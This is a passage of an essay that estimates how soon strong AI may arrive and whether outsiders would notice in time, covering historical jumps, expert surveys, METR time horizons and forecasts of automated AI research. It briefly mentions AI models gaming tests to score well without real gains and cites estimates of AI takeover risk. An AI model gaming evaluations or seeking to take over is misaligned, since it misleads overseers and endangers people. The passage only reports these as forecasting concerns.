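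The researcher Katja Grace (2021) accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious, but disputes the comparison with fire alarms because people often ignore real ones. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, an alarm rang as well, and the participant whose companions were actors still stayed seated. All ten people who died in a 1979 Woolworths fire were in the restaurant, where some diners had wanted to finish their meals. Grace thinks that when alarms do work, it is often because they wake people up or because some authority has already decided that everyone must leave.

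More important, society has acted on many dangers without everyone agreeing at once. A few scientists worried about damage to the ozone layer, others investigated, and a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences led to bans on the chemicals responsible. Concern about recombinant DNA experiments also started with a few biologists and grew despite opposition. Grace expects concern about AI to rise in the same uneven way, substantially but too slowly. On this view, we can also create our own alarm by agreeing in advance what we will do if a particular thing happens.

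Later research also limits what we can conclude from the smoke experiment. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis in which the presence of others did not discourage people from helping in violent or dangerous emergencies, and could even encourage them. In security-camera footage of public violence from three countries, someone intervened in nine out of ten incidents. But witnesses to a fight can see that it is dangerous, whereas the students could tell themselves that the smoke was steam. People who disagree about whether an AI system is dangerous are in a situation closer to the students'.

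### How people reacted in 2025 and 2026

The record so far supports Yudkowsky's prediction that disagreement would continue. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* notes that AI has passed earlier proposed markers, yet most people did not conclude that strong AI was imminent. It adds that some people saw the release of ChatGPT as a partial alarm because it raised public awareness of AI and led to much more safety work.

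A clearer test came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company considered the model so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. Even specialists disagreed about whether this was a real warning sign. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier called the announcement a marketing stunt, while others in the field supported Anthropic. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a reaction that it "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders could not evaluate the model themselves.

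But people acted despite the disagreement. By May, major companies and governments were clamouring for access to see what attackers might soon be able to do, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). The think tank IAPS, in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, told policymakers to treat such models as an urgent national security risk. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, complained that people had ignored earlier warnings but was pleased that "key people believe it now".

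I think Yudkowsky was right that nobody would agree on a signal, but too pessimistic about the consequences. Warning time, as defined at the start, begins when the evidence prompts decision-makers to act, and a few companies and ministries can act while everyone else is still arguing. In this case, though, they were responding to software flaws, which companies already know how to fix and have a commercial reason to address. Losing control of an AI is a less familiar problem, and the same officials might well respond to it more slowly.

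### How common are sudden jumps?

To find out whether the nuclear case was typical, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* examined 38 historical trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measured each jump by how many years early it came, extending the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential curve to see when it would have reached the new level. If a speed record had been rising by 2 mph a year and a new machine beat the expected record by 50 mph, the machine was 25 years early. The investigation counted jumps of 10 to 100 years as moderate and longer ones as large, and called a jump "robust" if it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

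*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that caused large, robust jumps in progress. Some of the biggest jumps involved crossing the Atlantic.

| Event | What improved | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
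| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

A technology may jump ahead on one measure but not on another. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend in explosive power per unit of weight, but AI Impacts (2015) found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. Early bombs were therefore a much bigger advance for an air force limited by the few tons its planes could carry than for one limited by its budget.

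Some jumps were also foreseeable. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for sixteen years before 1919, but they could not affect the transatlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles. By then they were around four times as fast as the best liners. Grace argues that people who followed rockets in the 1950s could similarly have predicted the jump in 1957. Steady progress can look like a sudden leap on a measure that changes only after a threshold is passed.

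About 32% of the trends had a large, robust jump at some point, but many of them covered centuries. The average rate was about 0.1% per trend per year, or roughly 1% per decade. Smaller jumps could still ruin a plan, so we might count every jump of more than ten years' progress, including the less certain cases. There were 88 of these, compared with 14 large, robust ones (a single event can cause jumps in several trends). If the yearly rate rises in proportion, it is about 0.6%, or 6% per decade. I would therefore start with a 1% to 6% chance that any one measure of AI ability jumps by at least ten years' progress in the next decade.

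This estimate is rough, with errors in both directions. The researchers mostly picked trends they thought might contain jumps, which makes the rate too high; AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound for similar technologies. But most of the jumps happened after 1800, while many of the trends include long earlier periods with little progress, which makes the rate too low for modern technology. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate count in which 12 of 50 technologies (24%) showed a big jump. Its author guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave 8%, a quarter of AI Impacts' figure.

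Progress in AI looked smooth in the data. The ratings of the best chess programs had no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. Neither did image recognition when AlexNet, which helped start the current boom in neural networks, won a major contest in 2012. In general, jumps were most common in particular features of products, such as the size of a ship, with an average of 4.6 per trend. Measures closer to a product's overall performance averaged 0.3, and none of those jumps was large. This fits Hanson's view that progress becomes smoother as the category gets broader.

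But the danger may come from one ability rather than from average ability. Suppose twenty AI abilities each have an independent 6% chance of a jump in the next decade. The probability that at least one jumps is then 1 − 0.94²⁰, or about 71%. Overall ability could rise smoothly while hacking, persuasion or biological design moved far ahead of what anyone had prepared for.

The study may also miss speed-ups in progress, the kind of surprise that now worries forecasters most. If AI progress doubles in speed, after a year it will be only one year ahead of the old trend, far below the ten-year threshold for a jump. The speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic would not count as a jump either. Grace did find that sharp changes in the rate of progress were common. They occurred in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one coincided with a jump. A jump is therefore a reason to expect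 faster progress afterwards, rather than a return to the old rate.

Whether something counts as a jump can also depend on the curve one expects. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing exponentially. But British warships had been growing along a steeper curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The acceleration did not last, and nobody built a bigger ship for about forty years. Forecasters who expect AI progress to accelerate will see fewer jumps than those who expect a straight line, but they may be wrong about how long the acceleration will last.

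### Predictions that came too early

A record of forecasts that predicted advances too late should also include those that predicted them too early, and AI has many of these. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took thirty-nine. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because computers would be better at the job within five years, but hospitals still train them.

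Fermi and Wilbur Wright were too pessimistic about their own projects, while Simon and Hinton were too optimistic about theirs. These examples give little reason to shift a forecast earlier or later, but they do give reason to widen it and to treat an expert's confident "decades away" as weak evidence.

To see how weak this evidence is, suppose we initially give strong AI a 10% chance of arriving within five years. Suppose also that experts say "decades away" 90% of the time when it is more than five years off, and 60% of the time when it isn't, because most of them can't see what the leading team is doing. Hearing them say it lowers our estimate from 10% to about 7% (0.06 ÷ 0.87). These figures are invented, but our estimate would change similarly little whenever experts say much the same thing shortly before a breakthrough as they did long before. Likewise, a prediction that strong AI is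 two years away should not move us much if its author has been saying so for twenty years.

### Was Mythos a jump?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview by combining about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that scores had been rising along a roughly straight line since early 2025 and that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. They were right about that version, but Anthropic's partners never received it.

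The index mostly measures how well a model can exploit a known flaw. The evidence is less clear on finding flaws, which is a different skill. The number of serious flaws that twenty-one organisations recorded in May was 262% above their 2025 baseline, but Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so people were also searching much harder. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

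People following the trend would have expected a model this good at exploiting flaws by about November 2026, and it came in April. By AI Impacts' standard, being seven months early is much too little to count as a jump. There had been other signs, too. IAPS points to capable models throughout 2025 and a notable improvement in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a step up in a field that was "already rapidly improving".

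That standard is too relaxed for a technology that changes this fast. The trend was only about fifteen months old, and the model was ahead of it by nearly half that time. Small gains on an index can also have large practical effects. In one of the institute's simulated attacks on a computer network, Mythos Preview completed every step in three of ten attempts, and no other model had ever completed them all. Mowshowitz thinks that Mythos was on trend for its size, but that the renewed ability to build larger models broke the trend. Either way, a plan that relied on having until November would have failed, unlike one that had started in 2025.

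## Estimating the chance that strong AI arrives soon

How early we should start preparing depends on how likely strong AI is to arrive early. Forecasters estimate this in several ways. The simplest method uses only how long we have waited so far, and the most elaborate methods model AI doing its own research. The elaborate methods use more evidence but need more assumptions, some of which nobody can check yet.

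### Seventy years without success

People usually date the field of AI to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by 2026 researchers had been trying to build strong AI for seventy years. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the rule of succession, which turns such a record into a probability. He used it to estimate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far.

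Treat each year since 1956 as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and start by treating every value of that chance, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. After n failures in a row, the chance of failing again next year is (n+1)/(n+2). You would get the same answer by adding two imaginary trials to the real ones, one success and one failure, and working out the share of failures. To find the chance of failing for m more years, we multiply the chances for the separate years, and most of the numbers cancel:

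(n+1)/(n+2) × (n+2)/(n+3) × … × (n+m)/(n+m+1) = (n+1)/(n+m+1)

The chance of success within m years is therefore 1 − (n+1)/(n+m+1). After 70 years of failure, the chance of strong AI in the next ten is 1 − 71/81, or about 12%. For the next three years it is about 4%.

The rule is crude. In 1956, with no years of failure to count, it would have given strong AI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. It also gives 1960, when few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2026. And it gives the same 12% chance to any other goal that people have pursued without success since 1956, however easy or hard.

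In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), the researcher Tom Davidson first used Laplace's rule to get a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. He argued that this was too high because the rule assigns a 50% chance to the first year, so he replaced the 50% with a smaller number, 1/X. With his preferred choice of how quickly failures should lower the estimate, the chance of success within m years, after n years of failure, becomes m/(X+n+m−1). Setting X to 2 gives Laplace's rule again.

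Davidson chose X by asking what first-year chance we would give to other ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and to inventions that transformed work and society. He settled on values between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as the central estimate. If X is 300, the chance of success in the ten years from December 2026 is 10/379, or under 3%.

A trial need not be a year, either. Davidson also counted each fixed percentage rise in the total work done by AI researchers, or in the computing power behind the largest AI systems. He expected both to grow quickly, which packs many trials into a few years and raises the estimate. His results for AGI by 2036, as seen from 2021, were:

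| What counts as a trial | X = 1,000 | X = 300 | X = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A rise in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A rise in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

After weighting these and leaving some room for AGI being impossible, he arrived at 8%, and thought anything from 1% to 18% was plausible.

The calculation also shows that seventy years of failure should only slightly lower our estimate of the chance of success in any one year. With X at 300, that chance began at 0.33% and has fallen to 0.27%. Davidson concluded that anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have expected, before research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

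His method is to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort people put into AI and that they haven't yet succeeded. This person doesn't know that AI can write software or prove theorems, so we have to adjust their estimate for what we can see. Suppose we start at 5% for the next ten years, or odds of 5 to 95. If systems like today's are five times as likely to exist when strong AI is less than ten years away as when it isn't, the odds become 25 to 95, or about 21%. If they are twenty times as likely, the probability is about 51%. Most disagreement about timelines is about the size of that multiplier.

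### Asking the experts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. In that survey, AGI meant a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as a human.

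The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed before 2100, and in what year they would agree if they ever did. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement. Assuming the panel did agree, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement, with a median year of 2047.

People often quote the 2050 figure without the 80%. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, and perhaps 15% by the end of 2036. That is close to the answer from Laplace's rule, which rests on quite different reasoning.

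The wording makes these dates later than the ones that matter for safety. A system that a company uses only internally does not count, however powerful it is. A system that is for sale counts only once most of the panel agree that it qualifies, which could take years if, as Yudkowsky expects, people keep disputing the signs.

Surveys have other weaknesses. In 2022 the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, and a similar survey in 2023 gave 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field, and found that the answers depend heavily on how the question describes the milestone. The AI Futures Project points out that researchers in the 2023 survey gave very different forecasts when asked how likely a milestone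 was by a certain year than when asked in what year it would reach a certain probability. Anyone with a settled forecast would answer both questions consistently, so many of these experts probably worked out their answers on the spot.

### Extending a trend

Another approach is to measure what AI can do and project the trend forward. The most popular measure is METR's time horizon. METR finds out how long software tasks take human experts, gives the same tasks to AI models, and estimates the length of task at which a model reaches a given success rate. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds four times out of five on tasks that take an expert three hours, though the model itself may finish in minutes.

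When the spring survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, it is easy to calculate when it will reach any given length. The hard part is choosing the length. For the Automated Coder milestone, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project first thought that an 80% horizon of three working years was necessary. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that he cut this to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four. This table starts from Mythos Preview's score in May 2026 and counts a working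 year as 2,000 hours:

| 80% horizon needed | Doublings | Date if it doubles every 4 months | Date if it doubles every 5½ months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | 5.7 | Spring 2028 | End of 2028 |
| 1 working year | 9.3 | Mid-2029 | Summer 2030 |
| 3 working years | 10.9 | End of 2029 | Spring 2031 |

The dates differ by three years, and all of them are for the automation of coding, which is much less than strong AI. In August, Lifland and colleagues called the method's weaknesses "huge". They doubted that any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and noted that people disagree about the shape of the curve. An AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the curve may bend upwards before such an AI arrives. It could also bend downwards if companies run short of chips, money or electricity. METR's tasks are all in software, where a program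 often either works or doesn't, so a model could improve at them for years without becoming much better at work that is hard to check.

Forecasters have also extrapolated AI revenue. At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project put the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion, growing roughly fourfold each year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, close to the output of the world economy, by the end of 2031. The project gave this extrapolation some weight but noted that every earlier fast-growing technology sector had levelled off.

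An older method predicts that strong AI will arrive when computers match the human brain's computing power. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used it to predict a date of 2010, which he later changed to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each arrived at the late 2020s, which looks much more plausible now than it did then. Davidson's later model, which combined this method with the effect of AI helping with research, first gave 2040. With newer figures for computing power and software, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

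### Modelling AI that does AI research

A straight projection ignores the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project's model includes it, in three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. In the second, it acquires "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. This stage ends when AI equals the best human researcher and counts as a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In the third, AI improves itself without human help.

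The third stage can go quickly or slowly. New ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, but the AI also gets better at finding them. If the AI improves fast enough, progress keeps accelerating. If it doesn't, progress fizzles out until the company gets more computing power. Simulations of the model produced both results. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, who helped develop the model, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within one year, and 60% within three.

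A simpler model, published in August 2026, shows how the project dates the first stage. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made software engineers at leading companies twice as fast, that the gain over their unaided speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them twenty times as fast. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19 times their unaided speed, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

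The starting figure is hard to measure. METR found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times in one study, but thought these were too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average speed-up of four times in a survey. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to about September 2027.

The project's forecasts have moved in both directions since it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might become superintelligent:

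| Date of forecast | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is among the most likely years for AI to automate nearly all human work | |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding comes 3 to 5 years later than in the previous model | A better model of how AI speeds up research |
| April 2026 | The median for an Automated Coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Lifland) | Time horizons grew faster than expected |
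| August 2026 | The medians are November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland) | New methods, which gave similar dates |
| November 2026 | SAR is likely in 2027, with a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 | METR's report on Anthropic |

In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that the whole *AI 2027* team considered 2027 one of the most likely years for strong AI to arrive, or close to it. That year was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but his median had moved later by the time they published. Many people took the title as a prediction that strong AI would probably arrive in 2027, but even the most likely year can be improbable. For example, if 2027 has a 15% chance and no other year has more than 10%, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is still an 85% chance that strong AI won't arrive then.

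The forecast for November is a much stronger claim. It concerns TED-AI, a higher standard than strong AI, and assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to reach it. Projecting the recent growth in research taste gave SAR in July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. Projecting the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated gave late 2027, and projecting the speed-ups its staff reported gave mid-2028.

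They also went back to their full model and kept only the simulations that matched the acceleration they inferred from METR's report. In these, the median date for SAR was February 2027. When they also required a smaller acceleration in May 2026, the median moved later again.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on information about one company, Anthropic. If METR's estimate is too high, several of the results will be too early. The simulations selected for matching this acceleration are also unusual, because even the project's most aggressive forecast had given it less than a 4% chance. They may have matched because they describe the world correctly, or because a faulty model happened to give the right number. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but could not settle on an explanation.

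Lifland's August forecast was very wide, with a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Less than three months later, he thought SAR, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. METR's report was good evidence, but another report could move a forecast this sensitive just as far the other way.

### From automated research to superintelligence

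Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the November forecast gives too little attention to the gap between AI that can do AI research and strong AI. METR's report covers how far AI has automated AI research at Anthropic, but it contains no evidence about whether automated researchers could then build an AI that beats human experts at everything else. People with long timelines often accept that AI research will be automated but expect progress to slow afterwards because the AI will lack data from other fields.

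For example, an automated researcher can test a new method overnight by training a small model, but it can't run ten thousand peace negotiations overnight and learn which treaties will still hold in twenty years. If negotiating well requires that kind of experience, faster AI research won't provide it. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but has not studied it enough to be confident. He also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic.

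The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the fullest case on the other side in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Earlier in the year, he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. He now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could plausibly come in 2027.

AI's progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. In 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Toby Ord has objected that AI is automating proof but shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or finding new fields of study. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less for AI research, because mathematicians want to understand their subject, whereas AI companies mainly want methods that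 work. An AI that could try thousands of ideas and keep the best would be extremely valuable to such a company.

This argument supports the step to automated research better than the step beyond it. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) addresses the second step. Patel points out that methods invented for one purpose have often worked for many others. Researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it turned out to be good at producing text and images too. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming. Patel and a student also compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better model designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and artificial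 text, and AI researchers could do that work without being experts in medicine or law.

One critic replied that the hardest part is deciding what to measure, since an AI will find ways to score well without becoming more capable. Patel suggests tests that would be hard to cheat on, such as how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether an AI that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity.

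These tests would show whether an AI learns well in general. Patel's argument that automated researchers could improve AI at everything depends on this. But his own example of a current limitation supports Tadepalli. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's job. AI has improved at both kinds of work since GPT-3, and Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress again in a single year. That progress could still leave AI far better at tasks with checkable answers than at other tasks.

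### What informed people now believe

Patel has also interviewed several people who disagree about this step. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He puts the risk of AI taking over in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. In 2017, Hanson called far more cautious forecasts crazy.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo says AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, though this could also come in 2028 or 2029. The sceptic, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, sees too little evidence that AI could keep improving itself for long with a fixed supply of computing power. He gives a 10–20% chance that it will do so within three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Not long ago, people would have called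 these very short timelines.

Mowshowitz thinks SAR in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely, but would be surprised if nothing close to it had arrived by the end of 2028. He also worries that some people have begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation. He writes that a plan is bad if it assumes more time or if it fails when events take longer.

Other sceptics dispute the mood around AI as well as the numbers. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks that the leading companies and the competitive culture of San Francisco amplify any worry about AI. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, recalls that the main risks people warned about in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive on schedule, and says the leap from recent incidents to extinction "feels very religious". His argument is a good reason to discount the anxiety of people who work at these companies, but a weaker objection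 to time horizons and other test results, which don't depend on how worried anyone is. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, also argues against a fast takeoff. He predicted the boom in solar power and batteries long before most people, so he is not sceptical of rapid change in general.

### The forecasters' record

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared a large set of forecasts with the previous eighteen months of AI progress (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months tended to take between six and eighteen.

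Todd's forecasts were bolder than most, but some were still far too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI had scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

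The biggest forecasting error was about unsolved mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked over 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. AI did so in September 2026. Todd had given it a 7% chance by December 2027. Experts in a 2025 survey had disagreed widely, and a quarter of them gave it an 81% chance by 2040 while another quarter gave it only 30%.

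Todd found two mistakes in his early forecasts. After AI progress sped up in 2024, he expected it to slow partway back to its old rate, but it didn't. He also misjudged how test scores rise. If each step of progress doubles the score, going from 2% to 4% takes as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that fails nearly every question may be only a few steps from answering most of them correctly.

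This record is a reason to trust slow forecasts less. Suppose AI progresses twice as fast as the experts in the spring survey expected. The date for their 25% estimate, about thirteen years away, moves from 2039 to 2033, and their median moves from 2050 to 2038. Multiplying by their 80% chance that AGI arrives at all gives roughly 20% by 2033, 40% by 2038, and about a third by the end of 2036. That is more than double their original figure for 2036.

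But the record doesn't justify halving every forecast. The misses are not independent, since mathematics, programming and time horizons all improved faster than expected during the same eighteen months, probably for some of the same reasons. The misses also mostly concern tests, whereas forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. Strong AI is at least as different from a test score as growth or employment is. Over a longer period, some forecasts, including Simon's and Hinton's, predicted advances in AI years or decades too early.

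Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Todd had corrected both of his by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved, so adjusting them further would correct for the same mistakes twice. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later for good reasons, but subsequent events pointed to earlier dates.

### A range for the next three years

We can now put a range on the chance of strong AI by the end of 2029, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. Strong AI could do AI research itself, so it is unlikely to arrive before AI research is largely automated. The chance of strong AI by the end of 2029 is therefore roughly the chance that AI takes over AI research by then, multiplied by the chance that, if this happens, strong AI also arrives by then.

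| | AI takes over AI research by the end of 2029 | Strong AI follows in time | Strong AI by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 35% | 30% | About 10% |
| Middle | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Bold | 75% | 70% | About 50% |

The first column runs from the view of someone who doubts METR's estimate to a view somewhat less confident than Kokotajlo's. In the second column, the cautious figure is for someone who gives Tadepalli's bottleneck a lot of weight, and the bold one is for someone who mostly accepts Patel's reply. These figures are judgements, and other people could reasonably choose somewhat different ones.

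A defensible range is therefore about 10% to 50%. Erdil's figures for rapid self-improvement fall near the bottom of this range. The experts in the spring survey would probably give less than 10%, but they answered a stricter question before METR's report came out, and they have tended to underestimate progress. The AI Futures Project would give more than 50%, but it relies heavily on evidence from one company and on a model that had just failed an important test.

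Over ten years, to the end of 2036, the range is about 30% to 80%, which is higher but no narrower. The bottom is close to the survey result after doubling the pace. The top is no higher because there could be a long delay between automated research and strong AI, or some obstacle that nobody has noticed.

The three-year range could change quickly. If a company shows in 2027 that it has a SAR, only the second step will remain. The chance of strong AI by the end of 2029 would then rise to between 30% and 70%, or higher because there would be more time for that step. If nothing close to a SAR exists by the end of 2028, even Mowshowitz will be surprised, and the bold estimate will have been wrong about the first step.

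## Whether people outside the companies would notice in time

If AI speeds up AI research, the staff doing the research will see it first, and governments, forecasters and the public will find out when somebody tells them. The most alarming forecasts for 2027, for example, depend heavily on what Anthropic let METR publish.

### Why a short delay can use up the warning

If AI progress doubles in speed, a year's worth takes six months, so a dangerous model arrives sooner even if each model is only a little better than the last.

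Any delay in telling outsiders makes this worse. For example, a company's staff might see clear signs of danger when a dangerous system is still three years away at the old rate of progress, and officials might not hear about the signs until six months later.

| Speed of research | From first signs to dangerous system | Warning for officials |
|---|---|---|
| Old rate | 36 months | 30 months |
| 2 times | 18 months | 12 months |
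| 4 times | 9 months | 3 months |
| 8 times | 4½ months | None: the system comes six weeks before the news |

Faster research cuts officials' warning disproportionately if news of it takes just as long to get out. If the system is G years away at the old rate, research runs s times as fast, and the news takes d years to get out, officials have G/s − d years of warning. For example, with a system 36 months away and a six-month delay, they would have 30 months at the old rate but three months, a tenth as long, if research ran four times as fast. Telling them at once would lengthen their warning by a fifth at the old rate, to 36 months, and triple it at the faster rate, to nine months.

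Even if outsiders got the news immediately, safeguards that take four years to prepare would be late in every row of the table. AI might help people build safeguards faster, but Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that safety research may be harder to speed up than other AI research because its results are harder to measure. They add that human institutions may keep responding at their old pace.

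### What outsiders can see for themselves

The performance of released models is the easiest evidence to get. Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which anyone can plot over time. But a company may use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, but Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

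Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on AI, disagrees about how much was hidden. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the writer points out that Anthropic's trend became steeper in late 2025 and that the change shows up in the ordinary ECI, though the data are sparse and noisy. If so, outsiders could have noticed the faster progress but had no good way to tell what caused it.

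Revenue is another public sign. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. This apparent acceleration may come from adding together two companies that each grow steadily. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three to four times a year, and Anthropic's ten times. If one company starts with $9 billion and grows 3.5 times every year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold every year, their total grows 4.2 times in the first year, 5.1 times in the second and 6.6 times in the third.

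Companies also describe their own progress, using measures they choose. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warned that this figure was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. Outsiders can tell from such a figure that work at the company has changed a great deal, but not whether its models are improving 10% faster or twice as fast.

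### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Outsiders got a much better view from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half people full time, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

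METR's access had limits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. But METR did learn when most of Anthropic's employees got access to each model. This date matters more than the release date for judging research speed, because a model can help build its successor as soon as staff can use it.

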